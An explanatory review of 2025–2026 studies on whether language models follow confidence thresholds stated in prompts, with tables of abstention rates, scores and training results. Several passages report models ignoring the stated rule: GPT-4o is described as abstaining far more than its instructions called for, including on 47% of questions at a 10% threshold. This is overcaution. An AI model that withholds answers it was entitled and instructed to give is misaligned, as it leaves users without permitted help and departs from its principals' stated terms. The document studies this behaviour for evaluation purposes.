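The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right is above 2/3, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would lower its expected score by abstaining as instructed. The paper's definition of the ideal behaviour also contains an error. It says the model should abstain if its probability of being right is greater than the target, instead of less.

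Penalties for wrong answers are not new, but benchmarks have usually applied them without telling the model. A model that answers often then does better when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains does better when it is large, so neither is best overall. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can be best at every threshold by adjusting its coverage. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it from right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a benchmark that leaves it out is closer to ordinary use.

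### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four large commercial models on SimpleQA with the reward form. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The last three columns use the penalty form at t = 0.5, where always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Accuracy with no rule: without / with check | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated, with check |
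|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. With the rule stated, the check raised the score at every threshold, including t = 0. But the method was different at t = 0, where the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain.

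Stating the rule improved all four scores, and abstention rose with t in all cases but one. However, at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence, but the score alone can't confirm that, because a model that ignored the threshold could get the same result.

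### What obeying requires

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates three requirements:

- Abstention is a reply the model can give.
- The model applies the threshold to a probability of being right.
- The model has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it.

If the model's estimates don't depend on the stated threshold t, raising t can only turn answers into abstentions. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of post-training. The prompts used the reward wording from the 2026 version, with or without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects.

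| Model | No extra line: no rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Extra line: no rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
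| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At t = 0.75, the line raised the mean abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise with t.

An abstention rate of 93% left little room for an increase, but Phi-4 and three other models had rates between 38% and 66%, and theirs rose by at most 3.4 points. Results with other wordings suggest that offering abstention matters more than restricting the form of the reply. At t = 0.75, asking for a reply of a few words cut abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

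Without the line, the checkpoints also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. This or a similar reversal affected 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for the worst checkpoint. Some reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may change the model's estimate.

A model can follow the rule and still have a flat abstention rate, because if it gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on those questions at all three thresholds. With the line, the final OLMo 3 abstained at all three on 483 of the 500 questions, and when forced to answer those it got 32% right. It may have followed the rule with estimates that were too low, or it may never have compared anything with the threshold.

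### Supplying the probability

To separate these explanations, Moon showed each model a question, its own earlier answer and a stated probability that the answer was right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is between 60% and 85%, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. At 20%, 40% and 95%, it should make the same decision under both thresholds.

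Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer fell between the two thresholds in the first group, then subtracted the fall in the second group. A model that applied the threshold exactly would score 1, and one unaffected by it would score 0. The checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually to the threshold also scores below 1, but Moon calculated that even a fairly gentle response would score 0.22.

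The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and the answer. The Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from at most 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51, so they could partly apply the rule in the abstract. When the prompt included a real answer, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their self-check about as much weight as the stated chance, which makes the test harder to interpret. OLMo 3 relied mainly on the stated chance, but when t rose by 0.40, the chance at which it switched to answering rose by at most 0.31.

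### When an external threshold wins

Moon compared the extra line with a system that applied the threshold outside the model. Moon first recalibrated P(True), the self-check score, on graded questions. The system then took the answer the model gave when told never to abstain and released it only if the recalibrated score exceeded t. In the reward form, a system's advantage over never answering is coverage × (accuracy − t), where accuracy is the share of given answers that are right.

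| Threshold t | Extra line: coverage, accuracy | Advantage | External threshold: coverage, accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7%, 82% | 0.025 | 46%, 71% | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9%, 84% | 0.008 | 17%, 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8%, 81% | −0.005 | 4%, 89% | 0.001 |

The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mostly because it answered many more questions. At 0.75 the difference was within the margin of error, and at 0.9 neither system did much better than abstaining on every question.

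These results used graded questions from the same two datasets for recalibration. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the external threshold answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75, did worse than never answering, and scored 0.071 below the extra line. A given self-check score evidently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious, which did less harm. It beat the extra line by 0.104 at t = 0.5 and roughly tied with it at t = 0.75.

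### Evidence that models partly respond

The best evidence that language models respond to a stated threshold comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and told models to choose a fifth option, asking an oracle for advice, if their confidence was below the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's confidence had similarly large effects on whether it abstained.

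GPT-4o nevertheless applied the threshold badly. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence in advance, from its calibrated probability for the chosen option. The fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was about

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in per cent. Obedience would make this threshold equal to the confidence. At 80% confidence it was only 46%, and even at 100% it would be 82%, so GPT-4o was always more cautious than its instructions. Moon adds that it abstained on 47% of questions at a 10% threshold. With four options, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being right, so an obedient model with sound estimates would have answered them all.

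In an experiment with no stated threshold, Kumaran and colleagues also intervened directly in Gemma 3 27B. They added a pattern taken from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence questions to the model's internal activations. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. But they defined high confidence as a large lead of the best answer over the abstention option, so the pattern may push the model towards or away from that option directly. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the model decides whether to abstain by estimating whether it is right.

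Wording mattered here too. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that a suitable prompt exists, but they are little evidence of how Gemma would respond to an ordinary one.

Moon reports that other studies also found weak or uneven responses. In RiskEval, the abstention rate barely changed as the stated penalty rose, and applying a threshold afterwards to the models' reported confidence gave better results. I-CALM found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's own result, since t is a reward for abstaining. To reconcile the two, Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns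 anything, but hardly to how much.

### Training on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to train the final OLMo 3 7B to follow a stated threshold, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training examples stated t = 0.5 or t = 0.9 and had the model answer only when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded t. A later version used four thresholds. The table shows the share of questions answered.

| Stated t | Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
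|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although a model that followed the threshold would answer at least as many. One likely reason is that only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer at t = 0.9, so the model mostly learned to abstain whenever the threshold was unfamiliar. The second version correctly answered less often as the threshold rose, and it scored better than never answering at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training. But it also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once. With both versions, asking for a reply of a few words raised coverage at t = 0.75 to 93% or more.

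Qwen2.5-7B did better with two training thresholds. At t = 0.75, a threshold not used in training, its score in the penalty form rose from −0.054 to 0.088. At t = 0.9, the target response was to answer for about 29% of its training questions, so it had many more examples of when to answer.

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results. In work on "reinforced hesitation" that Moon cites, a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. Training a model to have one level of caution may therefore be easier than training it to adjust its caution on request, but it would require a separate model for each penalty.

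### Model size and training

The closest comparison between small and frontier models gives both the same prompt wording and similar questions. On a checked subset of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four final checkpoints abstained detectably more at a threshold of t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75, but the frontier models generally did.

Size may be part of the reason. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed how often either model abstained on its own answers, and OLMo 3.1 32B didn't respond to the threshold either. Up to 32 billion parameters, larger models seem better at applying a threshold to a probability they are given, but not to their own answers. A model that knows more can still score well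 without using the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 more at t = 0.75 than it would have by never answering, although its abstention rate was nearly the same at every threshold.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap between information and behaviour in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. Within a model family, the difference between the two generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in larger models. Yet on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Those questions lacked an answer or the information needed to find one, so the result may not apply to facts that a model has only partly learned.

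The effect of post-training is less clear. Training on human or automated preferences made all four of Moon's small models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 9 percentage points. It also improved their scores under the stated rule, so this overconfidence doesn't explain the failure to follow the threshold.

The frontier models in the SimpleQA test also reason before they answer, which could let them estimate a probability and compare it with t. GPT-4o responded to thresholds without such reasoning, but its prompt included an instruction to estimate its confidence first and listed abstention as a numbered option. Moon varied the extra line and the post-training stage separately, but only in open models. The frontier models differ from those in both size and training, so it is still unknown how much each contributes to their stronger response.
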